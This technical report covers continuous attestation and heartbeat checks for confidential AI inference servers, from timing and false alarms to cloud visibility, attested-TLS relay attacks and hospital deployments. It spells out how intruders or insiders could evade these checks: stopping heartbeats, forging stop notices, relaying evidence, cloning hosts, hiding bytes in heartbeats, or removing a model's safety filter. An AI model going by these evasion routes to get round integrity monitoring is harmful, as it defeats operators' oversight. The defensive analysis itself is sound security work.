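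They also found a flaw in the usual method, in which the receiver starts a fresh timer whenever a beat arrives. A beat that arrives unusually fast starts the timer early, so the next beat is more likely to seem late. Their method counts from the time of sending. The host sends a beat every η seconds, and the verifier allows δ seconds for each to arrive. At δ seconds after the sending time of beat i, the verifier checks whether it has received beat i or any later one. If not, it suspects the host until one arrives. The verifier therefore suspects a stopped host within η + δ seconds, however the network behaves. Among all methods with the same interval and the same limit on detection time, this one is the most likely to be right at a random moment.

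In the worked example, an application needs to detect a crash within 30 seconds, with at most one mistake a month on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. The solution is to send a beat every 9.97 seconds and allow 20.03 seconds for it to arrive. The receiver then makes a mistake only if three beats in a row are lost or late.

MITRE's window of two intervals tolerates less loss. η is 60 seconds and the window is 120, so δ is also 60. If beat i is lost, the verifier checks for it just as the host sends beat i + 1, which cannot have arrived yet, so every lost beat causes an alarm. With the usual timer, a single loss still causes an alarm about half the time, because the next beat arrives in time only if it travels faster than the beat that started the timer.

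The fleet of 1,000 hosts sends 1.44 million beats a day. If the network loses one in 10,000, and losses are independent, 144 are lost each day. The chance that a host's beat and its next one are both lost is one in 100 million, so this happens about once every 69 days across the fleet. The table compares three windows for a verifier that counts from the sending time and almost immediately receives every beat that isn't lost.

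| Silence window | Consecutive losses that cause a false alarm | False alarms in the fleet | Average exposure if an intruder stops the beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | One | About 52,600 a year | 90 seconds |
| 150 seconds | Two | About five a year | 120 seconds |
| 210 seconds | Three | One in about 1,900 years | 180 seconds |

Suppose an intruder tampers with one host in the fleet each year and hides it by stopping the heartbeats. With a window of 120 seconds, the real alarm is one of about 52,600 that year, and the staff would almost certainly miss it. With a window of 150 seconds, it is one of about six, few enough for the staff to investigate each thoroughly. The altered host would send about 60 more answers in the extra 30 seconds, which seems a good trade.

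The operator could instead keep the limit at 120 seconds and send a beat every 30 seconds. A false alarm would then require three missing beats in a row. This would double the measurement work unless only every second beat included the slow kernel check.

These figures cover only silence. Lost beats never cause a mismatch, although unapproved updates do.

### Outages break the calculation

The figure of five false alarms a year assumes that losses are independent, but on a real network they often aren't. For example, a cable that fails for ten minutes blocks ten beats in a row from every host behind it. Chen and colleagues note that the assumption holds only if beats are far enough apart, and that the spacing needed depends on the system.

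Suppose each of the data centre's 25 network switches serves 40 hosts and restarts once a year for five minutes. Each restart silences 40 hosts at once, so restarts alone cause 1,000 false alarms a year, about 190 times as many as independent losses do. A 210-second window wouldn't prevent any of them.

The theory also assumes that message loss is independent of whether the sender has stopped. That is reasonable for accidents but false for an intruder, who alters a host and stops its beats as part of the same plan. The loss rate therefore measures how often honest hosts fall silent and can't be used to predict how often an intruder will silence a host. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the current loss rate from gaps in the message numbering and adjusting the timing to match, so that a network can be busier by day than at night without causing more mistakes. An intruder who can drop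 beats could manipulate that adjustment, just as they could manipulate a growing time limit.

When 40 hosts behind one switch stop sending heartbeats together, the switch is the most likely cause. The verifier can group them into one alarm so that staff don't have to open 40 investigations. It still shouldn't treat the hosts as clean, because an intruder might cause an outage or use one as cover. If the switch also carries users' questions, suspending trust in the hosts doesn't disrupt service further, since they couldn't have answered anyone. Once the connection returns, each host should answer a fresh challenge before it receives more work.

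The verifier can also lose its own connection. All 1,000 hosts would then appear to fall silent, and applying the rule strictly would shut down the fleet. An attacker could cause this deliberately to stop the service. MITRE leaves such attacks out of scope because TEEs protect secrecy and integrity but can't guarantee that a service stays available. A second verifier on a separate network path would help, because the operator could require both to report silence before acting on it.

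Trust also expires if a chip maker's online attestation service stops issuing verdicts, because the verifier then gets no fresh evidence. As a fallback, MITRE suggests that the verifier check the chip's certificates directly.

### How verdicts combine

A beat may contain several results, one for each kind of evidence. Behavioural monitoring can produce an alert as well as a pass or a failure. Spina and colleagues combine the results by fixed rules. Any failure makes the overall verdict a failure, so on a server with eight GPUs, one GPU with outdated firmware fails the whole host. If there are alerts but no failures, the overall verdict is an alert, and the host remains trusted while the verifier is notified.

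The rules don't count checks that the operator has switched off. The draft allows a hardware-only arrangement, where a host passes if its TEE is genuine and its firmware is current. Under that arrangement, the host with the altered filter library could pass every heartbeat. Spina and colleagues therefore require the publisher to list which checks are active, and a verifier that ignores the list can't tell which checks a pass covers.

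In the draft, the publisher reports silence as a failure, with the same consequences as a mismatch. That is the safe choice, but silence is weaker evidence of tampering. A mismatch in the filter library shows that the file differs from the approved one, while silence may only mean that a cable came loose. An operator could reasonably stop sending work to a silent host immediately but wait a few minutes before replacing it.

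A clean attestation after the silence helps, but it doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the host during the gap. If the host loaded an altered library in that time, IMA's log would still list it, as long as nobody had restarted the machine or disabled IMA. But an intruder who corrupted the kernel and then repaired it might leave no record.

### What follows an alarm

The verifier should first alert the staff and tell the load balancer to stop sending requests to the host. The operator can then isolate the host from the network while leaving it switched on. This preserves the contents of its memory, which may be the only evidence of an attack that changed no files.

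The next step is to revoke the host's keys. Spina and colleagues recommend that a key service release the keys for decrypting data and reaching storage only after the host passes its check, and revoke them if it fails, at which point the workload "effectively becomes inert". This is too optimistic for an AI server, which can keep answering questions without the key once the decrypted model weights are in its memory. Revocation prevents the server from loading the weights again or opening new data, but the host has to be isolated to stop it from answering.

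The host may also hold credentials that identify it to other services. Spina and colleagues recommend that these last no more than two or three reporting intervals, which is two to three minutes by default. If the services cannot revoke a credential directly, an intruder who holds one can use it until it expires. A failure also cancels any signed statement of compliance that the host received earlier, even if the statement has not expired.

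Spina and colleagues advise operators to replace a failed host rather than repair it. The replacement has to complete a full attestation and cannot inherit anything from the old host. This is sensible because an intruder with administrator rights may have left changes that nobody finds.

Replacing a compromised host doesn't remove the flaw that let the intruder in. In *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era*, Rogers (2026), who runs a company that sells continuous checks, Invary, argues that such checks cover the "patch gap", the weeks between the first attacks on a newly disclosed flaw and the typical fix. The checks can shorten each break-in during those weeks, but if the new host runs the same vulnerable version of Triton, the intruder can enter it the same way. The operator has to find the entry point, or at least block the route to it, before putting the new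 host into service.

For a large fleet, Spina and colleagues recommend automatic recovery, with human involvement that depends on how serious the failure is. A simple version would let the system replace up to ten hosts an hour automatically and require a person's approval for more. A single tampered host would then be out of service within minutes. If a switch failure silenced 40 hosts, a person would be alerted and could check the switch.

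## Why the scheme is hard to install in a cloud

An operator that owns its machines can read every log, install any measuring program and replace a failed host. A cloud customer gives up some of that control, and how much depends on what it rents. With a virtual machine, the customer installs the operating system. With a managed container service, the customer supplies programs packaged with their libraries, and the provider runs the machines and their kernels. With a managed model endpoint, the customer gets only a network address to send questions to, and the provider runs everything behind it.

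### What each customer can see

Spina and colleagues drew up a matrix of who should see which evidence. The cloud provider sees the hardware report and the firmware versions, but nothing about the software inside the TEE. The tenant who rents the virtual machine also sees the hash of its image and part of the start-up log. Only the application's operator sees the rest, including GPU reports, container hashes, files loaded since start-up and the results of kernel checks. The end user gets a summary tied to their own connection.

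One company can have two of these roles. If it rents a virtual machine and runs its own inference engine there, it is both tenant and application operator, and it can get every kind of evidence. If it moves the engine to a managed container service, it remains the application operator but can no longer collect the kernel evidence that the matrix assigns to that role. If it uses a model endpoint instead, it is in the same position as an end user. The matrix describes what a system built to the draft would show each party, and real cloud services may show less. The table gives the usual position in each arrangement.

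| Question | Rented virtual machine | Managed container service | Managed model endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the record of how the machine started? | Customer, from the virtual firmware upwards | Provider | Provider |
| Who can install a kernel-level sensor? | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Who can see the GPU's signed report? | Customer, if the GPU is in confidential mode | Provider, and the customer if the service passes it on | Provider, and the customer if the endpoint sends it with the connection |
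| Who knows the approved values? | Customer for its own software, provider for the firmware | Customer for its containers, provider for the kernel | Provider, unless it publishes them |

Even the rented virtual machine has a weak point, because its TPM is usually virtual. Anyone with the secret seed of the virtual TPM's identity key could recreate the key and impersonate the TPM. In slides for an IETF meeting, Sardar (2025) of TU Dresden used Microsoft Azure as an example and asked who owns that seed and who signs the key, but gave no answer. A customer that distrusts the provider's staff should find out before relying on the start-up record.

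### Containers that share a kernel

Containers share their host's kernel, so if a host runs 40 containers for 12 customers, IMA records every file it measures for them in one log. Each customer could then see which files the others run. One customer's unapproved update would also make the whole host fail the check, even if the other 39 containers were unchanged. And because the log lasts until the machine restarts, it keeps entries from old versions of a container that its owner replaces daily.

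The provider could hide the other customers' log entries and show only their hashes. A customer could still replay the log and confirm that it matches the TPM's register, but couldn't tell whether a hidden entry was another customer's program or an intruder's.

A better solution is to give each pod (a group of containers that run together) its own kernel, which can then keep a separate log. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes Confidential Containers, an open-source project that does this by running each pod in its own small virtual machine inside a TEE. NVIDIA says existing applications need no rewriting.

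NVIDIA's design is for bare-metal machines, where the company installing it controls the layer beneath the virtual machines. Customers of a managed container service don't control that layer, so they have to wait for the provider to offer something similar. Each pod also needs memory for its own operating system. The design doesn't protect network traffic between applications, so they have to set up their own encrypted connections.

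### Hosts that live for minutes

Cloud customers often start hosts when demand rises and stop them when it falls. If an operator keeps 1,000 virtual machines running and each lasts 20 minutes, the operator starts and stops 72,000 a day. Each new host needs a signing key that the verifier can link to it, and each stopped host stops sending heartbeats. If the verifier treated every silence as possible tampering, it would raise 72,000 false alarms a day, compared with about five a year from lost heartbeats in a permanent fleet with a 150-second window.

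The system that stops hosts can notify the verifier of planned stops. An intruder might forge a notice to explain why an altered host has stopped sending heartbeats. On accepting any notice, the verifier should therefore immediately withdraw trust from the host, and the load balancer should stop sending it work, so that a forged notice only takes the altered host out of service.

Software can issue the keys too. SPIRE is an open-source program that automatically gives running programs short-lived credentials. Spina and colleagues suggest that it issue them only to hosts that have passed attestation. They warn that SPIRE's own checks are no substitute for attestation. Those checks use details such as where the scheduling system placed a program, which would be the same for an altered copy.

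Short lives also limit how long tampering lasts, because an intruder's changes to a running host disappear when the host stops, within 20 minutes. But its logs and memory disappear too, so the operator has to send the logs elsewhere while the host is still running. Short lives are mostly a problem for front ends and small filter models. A GPU server for a large model takes several minutes to start and load 140 gigabytes of weights, so operators have reason to keep it running.

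### Patches that the provider installs

The provider maintains the firmware beneath a rented virtual machine. If the provider changes the virtual firmware that starts each machine, the launch digest in the TEE's report can change too, and a customer that approved only the old digest will see a mismatch even though nobody tampered with the host. If the provider restarted the fleet of 1,000 hosts on new firmware over seven days without notice, about 143 hosts would fail the check each day, and each would lose trust immediately under MITRE's rules.

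A customer can't set a minimum version for a digest, because nobody can tell from two hashes which firmware is newer. The customer can calculate the new digest itself only if it has a copy of the new firmware. Otherwise it has to accept the provider's signature on the digest, which protects it from outside intruders but not from an insider who can use the provider's key.

Version numbers can also be false. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited Private Processing, the Meta service that runs AI models on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. According to its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who had compromised old firmware could make it report a newer patch level. Meta responded by having the phone read the patch level from a certificate signed by AMD and compare it with a minimum written into WhatsApp's code. This stops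 firmware from passing with a false version number, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has the secret that researchers extracted from AMD's Milan processors.

### Eight GPUs and eight reports

For a server with eight GPUs, Spina and colleagues require eight reports, the total number of GPUs, and a separate verdict for each GPU. The total and the separate verdicts make it harder for a host to leave out a GPU that failed. They leave each operator to plan for the workload of frequent GPU checks.

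A fleet of 1,000 such servers with a 60-second heartbeat interval produces 8,000 GPU reports a minute, or 11.5 million a day. If one report in 10,000 fails for a reason other than tampering, such as a timeout, about 1,150 heartbeats a day would wrongly fail. The operator can have the host retry a failed GPU report once before counting it as a failure. The operator can also request GPU reports less often than file measurements, since the firmware versions in GPU reports seldom change.

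The reports describe the GPUs but don't protect the data passing between them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (white paper, 2025, updated October 2026) says that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt this traffic. Meta relies partly on the link's speed and the lack of commercial tapping equipment to protect it. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell servers can encrypt the links between up to eight GPUs.

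### Someone else's verification service

The easiest way to check a cloud host's evidence is to send it to a verification service run by the provider and accept the signed verdict. Spina and colleagues expect customers who rent virtual machines to do this by default, although the provider is then vouching for its own machines.

A tenant can check the evidence itself, but each additional cloud adds work. Spina and colleagues say that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud can all meet their rules for linking evidence to a connection. But the evidence format, the field that contains the link and the certificate chain differ between platforms, so a verifier for three clouds may need three sets of checking code. In *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck reviewed 110 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found significant gaps in research on mixed infrastructure.

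Meta fetches NVIDIA's expected values for its GPUs in advance so that checking a GPU doesn't depend on a live service. When a virtual machine starts, it compares these values with the GPU's report and shuts down if they don't match. A failure of NVIDIA's service would not immediately stop Meta from starting hosts, although it could delay approval of a new driver.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong server

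A customer can check the evidence correctly and still send its data to an altered machine. Most internet services encrypt their connections with TLS, which uses a certificate to show whose server the client has reached. The certificate doesn't show what software the server is running. Attestation does, but on its own it doesn't show that the client is connected to the server that produced the evidence. If a hospital connects to a machine that an attacker controls, the attacker can forward the hospital's attestation request to an unaltered server, return that server's genuine evidence and read the patients' questions. The unaltered server's heartbeats continue to pass during the attack.

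*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) therefore treats a valid identity and valid evidence as insufficient if they belong to different machines. The usual way to link them works as follows:

1. Software inside the TEE creates a key pair for the connection.
2. It puts a hash of the public key into the field of the hardware report that it can fill in itself.
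3. The hospital verifies the report and compares that hash with the public key the server is using for the connection.
4. If they differ, the hospital closes the connection before it sends any patient data.

This defeats simple forwarding, because the attacker doesn't have the private key that matches the public key in the report. Two lines of research in 2026 found that this defense isn't always enough.

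The first concerns diversion, in which an attacker redirects the connection to a different server running the same software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard. Both send attestation evidence in place of the normal certificate, so the client learns what the server is running but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any machine in the world that runs the approved software in a TEE, and one compromised TEE of this kind puts all these connections at risk.

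Someone who owns a machine can realistically compromise it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small, cheap device that sits on a server's memory connection and drops chosen writes. They used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX, a TEE for virtual machines. The attacker needs physical access to only one machine, which need not be in the hospital's cloud.

The second finding concerns relay attacks, in which the client accepts evidence from one machine while connected to another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways of linking evidence to a connection during the handshake, the exchange that sets up the encryption. None prevented the attack. The attacker must obtain the temporary private key that the TEE created for the connection. This is difficult, though the researchers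 say it doesn't require physical access. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, explains that the server sends its evidence before the key that will encrypt the data exists, so the evidence can't be tied to that key.

The researchers propose attesting after the handshake. Their document is a working draft, but a conference has accepted the paper behind it, and the formal models are public. They also have their own proposal for the replacement. Sardar adds in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a talk with the same title as the paper, that the IETF and an industry attestation group have acknowledged both kinds of attack.

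### How vendors responded

Several vendors accepted the relay finding. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists its own product among those affected, along with Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing. Cocos AI published a security advisory in March 2026, and Edgeless Systems did so in July. Privasys, another vendor, archived its affected code on 4 September and switched to performing attestation after the handshake. The researchers' September draft still classifies Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable.

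Meta's white paper of 20 October describes evidence that contains the client's nonce and a hash of the server's public key, which is one of the seven combinations the draft lists as insecure. Meta also records the identities of its authorised processors in an outside log, so a phone that checked a processor's identity against the log could reject a machine that isn't Meta's.

How much that helps is disputed. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to prove which organisation runs a machine, argues that such proof counters both diversion and relay attacks if the organisation keeps physical attackers out. This defence works well against a device like DDRop, but less well against a software flaw that leaks the temporary key from a machine inside a well-guarded data centre.

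Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative. Anjuna's system attests each machine, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and uses the secret to set up connections. Van Lare is right that the relay finding concerns the protocol and leaves the TEE hardware's protections intact. But an impostor running identical software in a genuine TEE could attest and receive the secret, contrary to his claim, so the operator would still need a list of the machines entitled to it.

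*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents another proposal, TLSLatch, which needs no changes to existing applications. TLSLatch attests the origin of the key material the server is using for the current connection. It holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds, then lets the connection continue normally. The paper reports tests on virtual machines protected by a Hygon processor, with three kinds of client.

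### When a load balancer ends the connection

In many cloud services, the client's encrypted connection ends at a load balancer, which decrypts the request, chooses a host and opens a second connection to it. The hospital sees the load balancer's public key, while the host's report contains the hash of a different key. The comparison fails even though nobody has tampered. If the hospital skips the comparison, it can't tell this load balancer from an attacker's machine.

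Spina and colleagues say this affects most real deployments, because firewalls that inspect web requests, content delivery networks and API gateways end connections in the same way. They give three ways to deal with it.

| Change | What it achieves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a load balancer that forwards connections without decrypting them | Links the client directly to the host | The load balancer can no longer inspect requests or route them by address or content |
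| Set up a second encrypted channel inside the first | Links the client to the host through any load balancer | Client and server both need extra software, and no standard exists |
| Attest the load balancer as well | Creates a chain of two checked connections | The client has to trust the load balancer, which can read every request |

The draft recommends the first option and says that many AI services don't need to route requests by content. Some do, because a load balancer may send a follow-up question to the host that already has the earlier conversation in memory, so that the GPU doesn't have to process it again. Without access to the request, the load balancer can only keep all traffic from one connection on the same host.

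Meta's service uses a form of the second option. A phone's request passes through an outside relay and several layers of Meta's load balancers, which choose a host by region and load. The attested connection runs inside this route and ends in the TEE, so the load balancers can't read the messages. Meta can require this connection because it writes the WhatsApp app. A cloud customer whose users connect with ordinary web browsers would have to build its own client.

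TLS session resumption can also weaken the link. A client that reconnects can resume an earlier session without requesting new evidence, so it may rely on a report from hours ago even though the host's heartbeats arrive every minute. Spina and colleagues suggest that sessions be resumable for no longer than one reporting interval. They also require operators to disable or reject early data, a feature that lets a returning client send its request before the handshake finishes. An attacker could replay such a request to a different host in the same pool. Disabling early data adds one network round trip when a client reconnects.

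### The cost in speed

In NVIDIA's test of its own product, confidential mode reduced output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5% and increased the typical time to produce each token by 0.9% to 8.1%. A fleet that lost 7.5% of its output would need 1,082 hosts to do the work of 1,000. NVIDIA's summary describes performance as up to 98% of normal, but output per GPU fell to 92.5% of normal in the worst case.

The test used one model on one type of server, with serving software that its developers had adjusted for confidential mode. Both runs took place in a virtual machine, so the result excludes any slowdown from using a virtual machine instead of a physical one. The test measured steady operation, with attestation done once at start-up, so the result also excludes the overhead of repeated heartbeats. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first token among its measurements but gives no figures for it in the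 table. Users notice that delay, so an operator should measure it with its own model and prompts.

Thomas and colleagues independently tested repeated checks, but without any GPU work, so adding their result to NVIDIA's figure would give a rough guess at best.

A private design can have other drawbacks that neither test measured. Meta turns off the cache that would keep the model's intermediate results between requests, and the phone resends the conversation history each time. This limits what an intruder could find on the server, but the GPU must reprocess the whole history for every new message.

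### Services that publish their measurements

Customers of a model endpoint can check the software themselves only if the provider publishes the approved values. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for Apple's devices. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple records every production build in a public log, and a user's device communicates only with servers whose measurements match an entry. Apple also provides a virtual research environment where outsiders can test its claims.

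Meta describes a similar arrangement for Private Processing in more detail. Before releasing a new version of a program, Meta sends the program's hash to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs the hash and adds it to a log. When a phone connects, the server supplies a fresh hardware report, a list of what it has loaded and Cloudflare's signature for each item. The phone refuses the connection if a signature is missing or has expired, or if Meta has revoked an item.

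Meta lets eligible researchers examine the programs, the revocation lists and the identities of authorised processors, though it may delay releasing some programs, typically by up to 90 days, while vendors fix undisclosed flaws. It keeps the models and system prompts private, so a researcher could see that Meta had logged a new system prompt but not whether the new wording made summaries less accurate.

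The log also requires trust in Cloudflare. Meta says it is a simple log without a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that would let outsiders prove that nobody had rewritten earlier entries. In a separate audit, NCC Group (2025) concluded that attacks on chosen individuals are infeasible provided that Meta does not collude with an outside company such as Cloudflare. It also reviewed the source code and found no way around the limits on how the service uses data.

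Meta's revocation list works somewhat like a heartbeat. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours. A dishonest host could keep presenting an old list that still approved a revoked program, but only until the signature expired. The longest exposure would be about a day, compared with two or three minutes for the silence windows in MITRE's scheme.

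The fresh report for each connection contains the same launch digest, so it wouldn't reveal a kernel corrupted since start-up. Meta restarts all the virtual machines regularly and releases a new base image every week, so a change that existed only in memory would disappear at the next restart.

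## Why customer-controlled machines are harder still

WhatsApp's users need evidence about Meta's servers because Meta has the administrator rights. If a hospital runs a developer's model in its own data centre, the hospital's staff have those rights, and the developer wants evidence that they haven't copied the weights or switched off the filter.

The hospital and the developer both want to detect an outside intruder who alters the filter library, and the hospital can do that with its own baseline and verifier. The difficulties start when either suspects the other.

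### What each side wants to protect

A customer may have an innocent reason to tamper. If the filter keeps blocking legitimate questions about drug doses, a frustrated administrator might remove it to help the doctors. A dishonest administrator might sell the weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that organisations holding a model's weights can remove its safety behaviour, and that the provider's safeguards are then "no longer universally enforceable". The warning concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a developer that licenses secret weights may still be able to keep some control.

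The hospital's main concern is its patients' data. DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, describes a hospital case in which the AI vendor has to trust the hospital not to extract the model, and the hospital has to trust the vendor not to send scans elsewhere. Heartbeats add to the messages leaving the hospital, and they are sent by software the hospital didn't write. Even without patient data, they can reveal how many machines the hospital runs and which patches those machines lack. IMA's log also contains file paths, which might include a patient's name.

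The hospital may also have to keep data in a particular country. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* points out that the US CLOUD Act can require a provider under American law to disclose data it holds abroad, so using a local server doesn't guarantee that the data stays in the country. Logs sent to an American developer could therefore become available to American courts.

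A developer that can withdraw a key can also stop the hospital's service. A government could order the developer to stop renewing keys, just as it could order it to close an online service. On 12 June 2026, US export controls led to a brief worldwide suspension of access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026). The article is an opinion piece in favour of open-weight models, but the hospital's concern about losing service is reasonable even if one rejects that argument.

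Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the computation needs full access to the weights, inputs and outputs, so the developer and the customer can't keep their secrets on separate machines. NVIDIA publishes a design in which the developer controls the weights and source code, while the customer decides which inputs enter, where outputs go and what anyone may log. A TEE is meant to enforce both sets of controls. NVIDIA acknowledges that whoever runs the machines can't assume the developer's code is harmless, so the hospital should still put its own firewall around the model.

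Heartbeats can preserve this division if the host signs them but leaves them readable to the hospital. The hospital's gateway can then inspect every field before letting them out, but can't change a field without invalidating the signature. A dishonest developer could still hide data in a field that looks random. At one heartbeat a minute, 32 hidden bytes per heartbeat add up to 46 kilobytes a day, which is too little for scans but enough for a lot of text. Sending heartbeats less often would reduce the leak but delay the detection of tampering.

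### Blocked traffic and isolated networks

Many organisations block outbound traffic unless someone has approved its destination. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows for this with a short list of outbound connections to the service that releases keys, the software registry, and NVIDIA's source of approved GPU values or a local copy of them. Sending heartbeats to an outside verifier adds one more destination to approve. If the hospital sends them through its own relay, it can delay or drop them but can't forge them, so the relay weakens the scheme only slightly.

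An isolated network has no connection to the outside at all. The usual answer is a local verifier, a machine in the hospital that holds the baseline and checks the serving hosts. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes an arrangement of this kind, with a key manager on the customer's premises:

1. The developer signs the virtual machine's image, encrypts the weights, and gives the key manager the decryption key and the rules for releasing it.
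2. The hospital's staff start the virtual machine on approved hardware.
3. The local verifier checks the virtual machine's processor, GPU and software by attestation. If they pass, the key manager releases the key over a secure channel.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The arrangement gives the developer less independence, because the hospital's staff can physically reach the machine that checks them. The verifier and key manager therefore need protection from their own administrators. For example, they can run in a TEE and keep keys in a hardware security module, a device designed to resist key extraction. If the hospital could edit the local baseline freely, it could approve its own tampering.

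An isolated verifier also relies on old information. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* requires operators of isolated networks to store the approved GPU values in advance. If NVIDIA revoked a firmware version on 2 March and the hospital imported its next update on 1 April, the local verifier would keep accepting the flawed firmware for 30 days.

Delayed reports can tell the developer what happened in the meantime. Suppose the hospital has 20 serving hosts that each send the local verifier one heartbeat a minute. Over 30 days they produce 864,000 heartbeats, less than a gigabyte at one kilobyte each, which an employee could carry out on a memory stick. If each record contains the hash of the previous one, the developer can tell when someone has removed a record from the middle. But the developer may learn of an alteration a month after it happens, too late to prevent the harm.

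Such reports would be easier to use if they had a common format. In August 2026 the company OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a specification for a portable signed record of which software ran and which policies applied to it. The announcement gives no results from an isolated site.

A contract can limit what the developer sees as strictly as a firewall can. If the hospital's contract forbids detailed telemetry, a local verifier can read the full logs and send the developer only a signed pass or fail result. The developer then can't tell whether a failure came from an altered filter or a late security patch. The contract could require the hospital to keep the logs and let an agreed auditor examine them after a failure, though the hospital could delay the audit.

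### Machines without the right hardware

A hospital may already own servers without TEEs. If the servers have TPMs, a local verifier can check how they started and which files they loaded. That is enough to detect many outside intruders, but the verifier can't stop the hospital's own administrator from reading the decrypted weights in memory. Delayed reports and a customer-held baseline don't prevent this either, because the hardware can't hide the weights from the administrator. The developer has to rely on the contract or refuse to install its most valuable models there.

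A hospital that upgrades its operating systems every few years might own suitable processors but be unable to use their TEEs because its operating system is too old. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, a host running Ubuntu 24.04 needs specially built software to use AMD's or Intel's TEE for virtual machines. Standard host support came with Ubuntu 25.04 for AMD and 25.10 for Intel.

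### Security agents and patches

Many organisations require every machine to run a security agent, a program that looks for malicious software. Some agents load a module into the kernel and inspect other programs, as a rootkit does, so a kernel check that doesn't account for them would report tampering.

NVIDIA's design largely keeps such software out. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* assigns control of the virtual machine's image to the developer, and the configuration template for containers forbids remote logins, commands run inside the container and administrator shells. The hospital can run its agent outside the TEE, where it can monitor network traffic but can't read the model's memory. This protects the weights, but the hospital can see less of what a program it has good reason to monitor is doing.

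If the agent has to run inside, a customer-held baseline can help. The hospital approves the agent's hashes, the developer approves the runtime binary's, and the verifier requires both sets to match. But the developer then has to accept a kernel module chosen by the party it is checking. A dishonest administrator could register a tool that edits the filter in memory and call it a security agent.

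The developer could review the agents itself. If its customers use ten products and each changes twice a week, it would have to approve 1,040 updates a year. The hospital's protection would also be out of date while it waited for each approval.

Urgent patches cause the same conflict. Suppose the hospital fixes a shared library overnight. The contract could let it approve the new hash provisionally and keep the service running for 48 hours while the developer reviews the change. A signed report would record who approved the hash and when, even if it arrived late. The developer would give up immediate enforcement, because the hospital could approve any alteration for those 48 hours.

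### Delayed upgrades

A customer may also refuse an update. The Entrepreneur article describes companies that have tested a model against hundreds of internal cases and have to repeat those tests when the provider changes it. A hospital has even more reason to be careful, since a new version might summarise a patient's notes differently. The hospital may be unable to undo an upgrade. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that servers with Hopper GPUs can't return to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier after moving to 1.8.0 or later.

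The customer-held baseline can specify the version each hospital has tested, and the developer can give each version an end date. Upgrades are also easier to accept when security fixes are separate from other changes. NVIDIA's packaged model servers, called NIM, come in production versions that receive only security and bug fixes, and in other versions that get monthly feature updates.

The verifier still has to accept software with known flaws until the end date. If the developer allowed six months after each release, a hospital could run a version of Triton that Wiz's attack could take over and still pass every check for months. With a local verifier, the problem lasts even longer if nobody brings it the new baseline, while delayed reports at least show the developer which customers are behind.

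### Restored and cloned machines

If a disk fails on Thursday and the hospital restores the host from Monday's backup, the heartbeat counter returns to Monday's value. The verifier then rejects the new heartbeats as replays, even though all the software is genuine. The verifier can solve this by treating the restored host as a new session, as it does after a reboot.

A clone is more dangerous because the unaltered host can report that it matches the baseline while the altered one answers the doctors. This is possible if the signing key is in a file or a virtual TPM that someone can copy with the machine, since both hosts can then send heartbeats under the same name. A key in a physical TPM stays with the chip, so a clone on another machine would have to register its own key.

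A local verifier can detect many clones by storing each host's latest counter outside the backup and rejecting repeated numbers. If reports are delayed, the developer finds the duplicates only when the next batch arrives. A baseline held by the customer doesn't help, because both copies can match it when the verifier checks them.

These checks slow disaster recovery. A replacement host has to register and pass attestation before it can serve anyone, just when the hospital most needs it. If the hospital also restores the local verifier from a backup, the verifier's counter records revert to older values, so every host should start a new session.

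### Leasing the key

The developer can lease the model's decryption key to limit how long a machine runs unchecked. The key manager releases the key only to a host that passes attestation, and the host may use it only until a set time. To keep using the key, the host has to pass attestation again with a fresh nonce. If it doesn't, the serving software has to stop answering and erase the key and the weights.

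The permission has to identify the serving program as well as the machine. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which two groups of containers on one machine ran different programs but produced identical attestation evidence. If the key manager had checked only that evidence, either group could have obtained the other's keys. The company, which sells this kind of software, therefore added an identity for each program.

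Suppose the hospital has a 24-hour lease that it renews once a day, and its doctors send the model 200 requests an hour. The host sends no heartbeats between renewals, but each renewal includes a fresh measurement of the loaded software. If someone replaces the filter library at a random moment, the exposure time is 12 hours on average and 24 at most. The altered host answers an average of 2,400 requests, and at most 4,800, before the verifier detects the change. In the earlier example, with a heartbeat every minute, the average exposure time was 36 seconds.

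Suppose a builder cuts the hospital's internet cable and the repair takes three days. If the outage starts just after a renewal, the model works for 24 hours and then stops for 48. If it starts just before a renewal is due, the model is unavailable for almost all 72 hours. The average loss is 60 hours, or 12,000 requests, even though the doctors can still reach the server over the hospital's own network.

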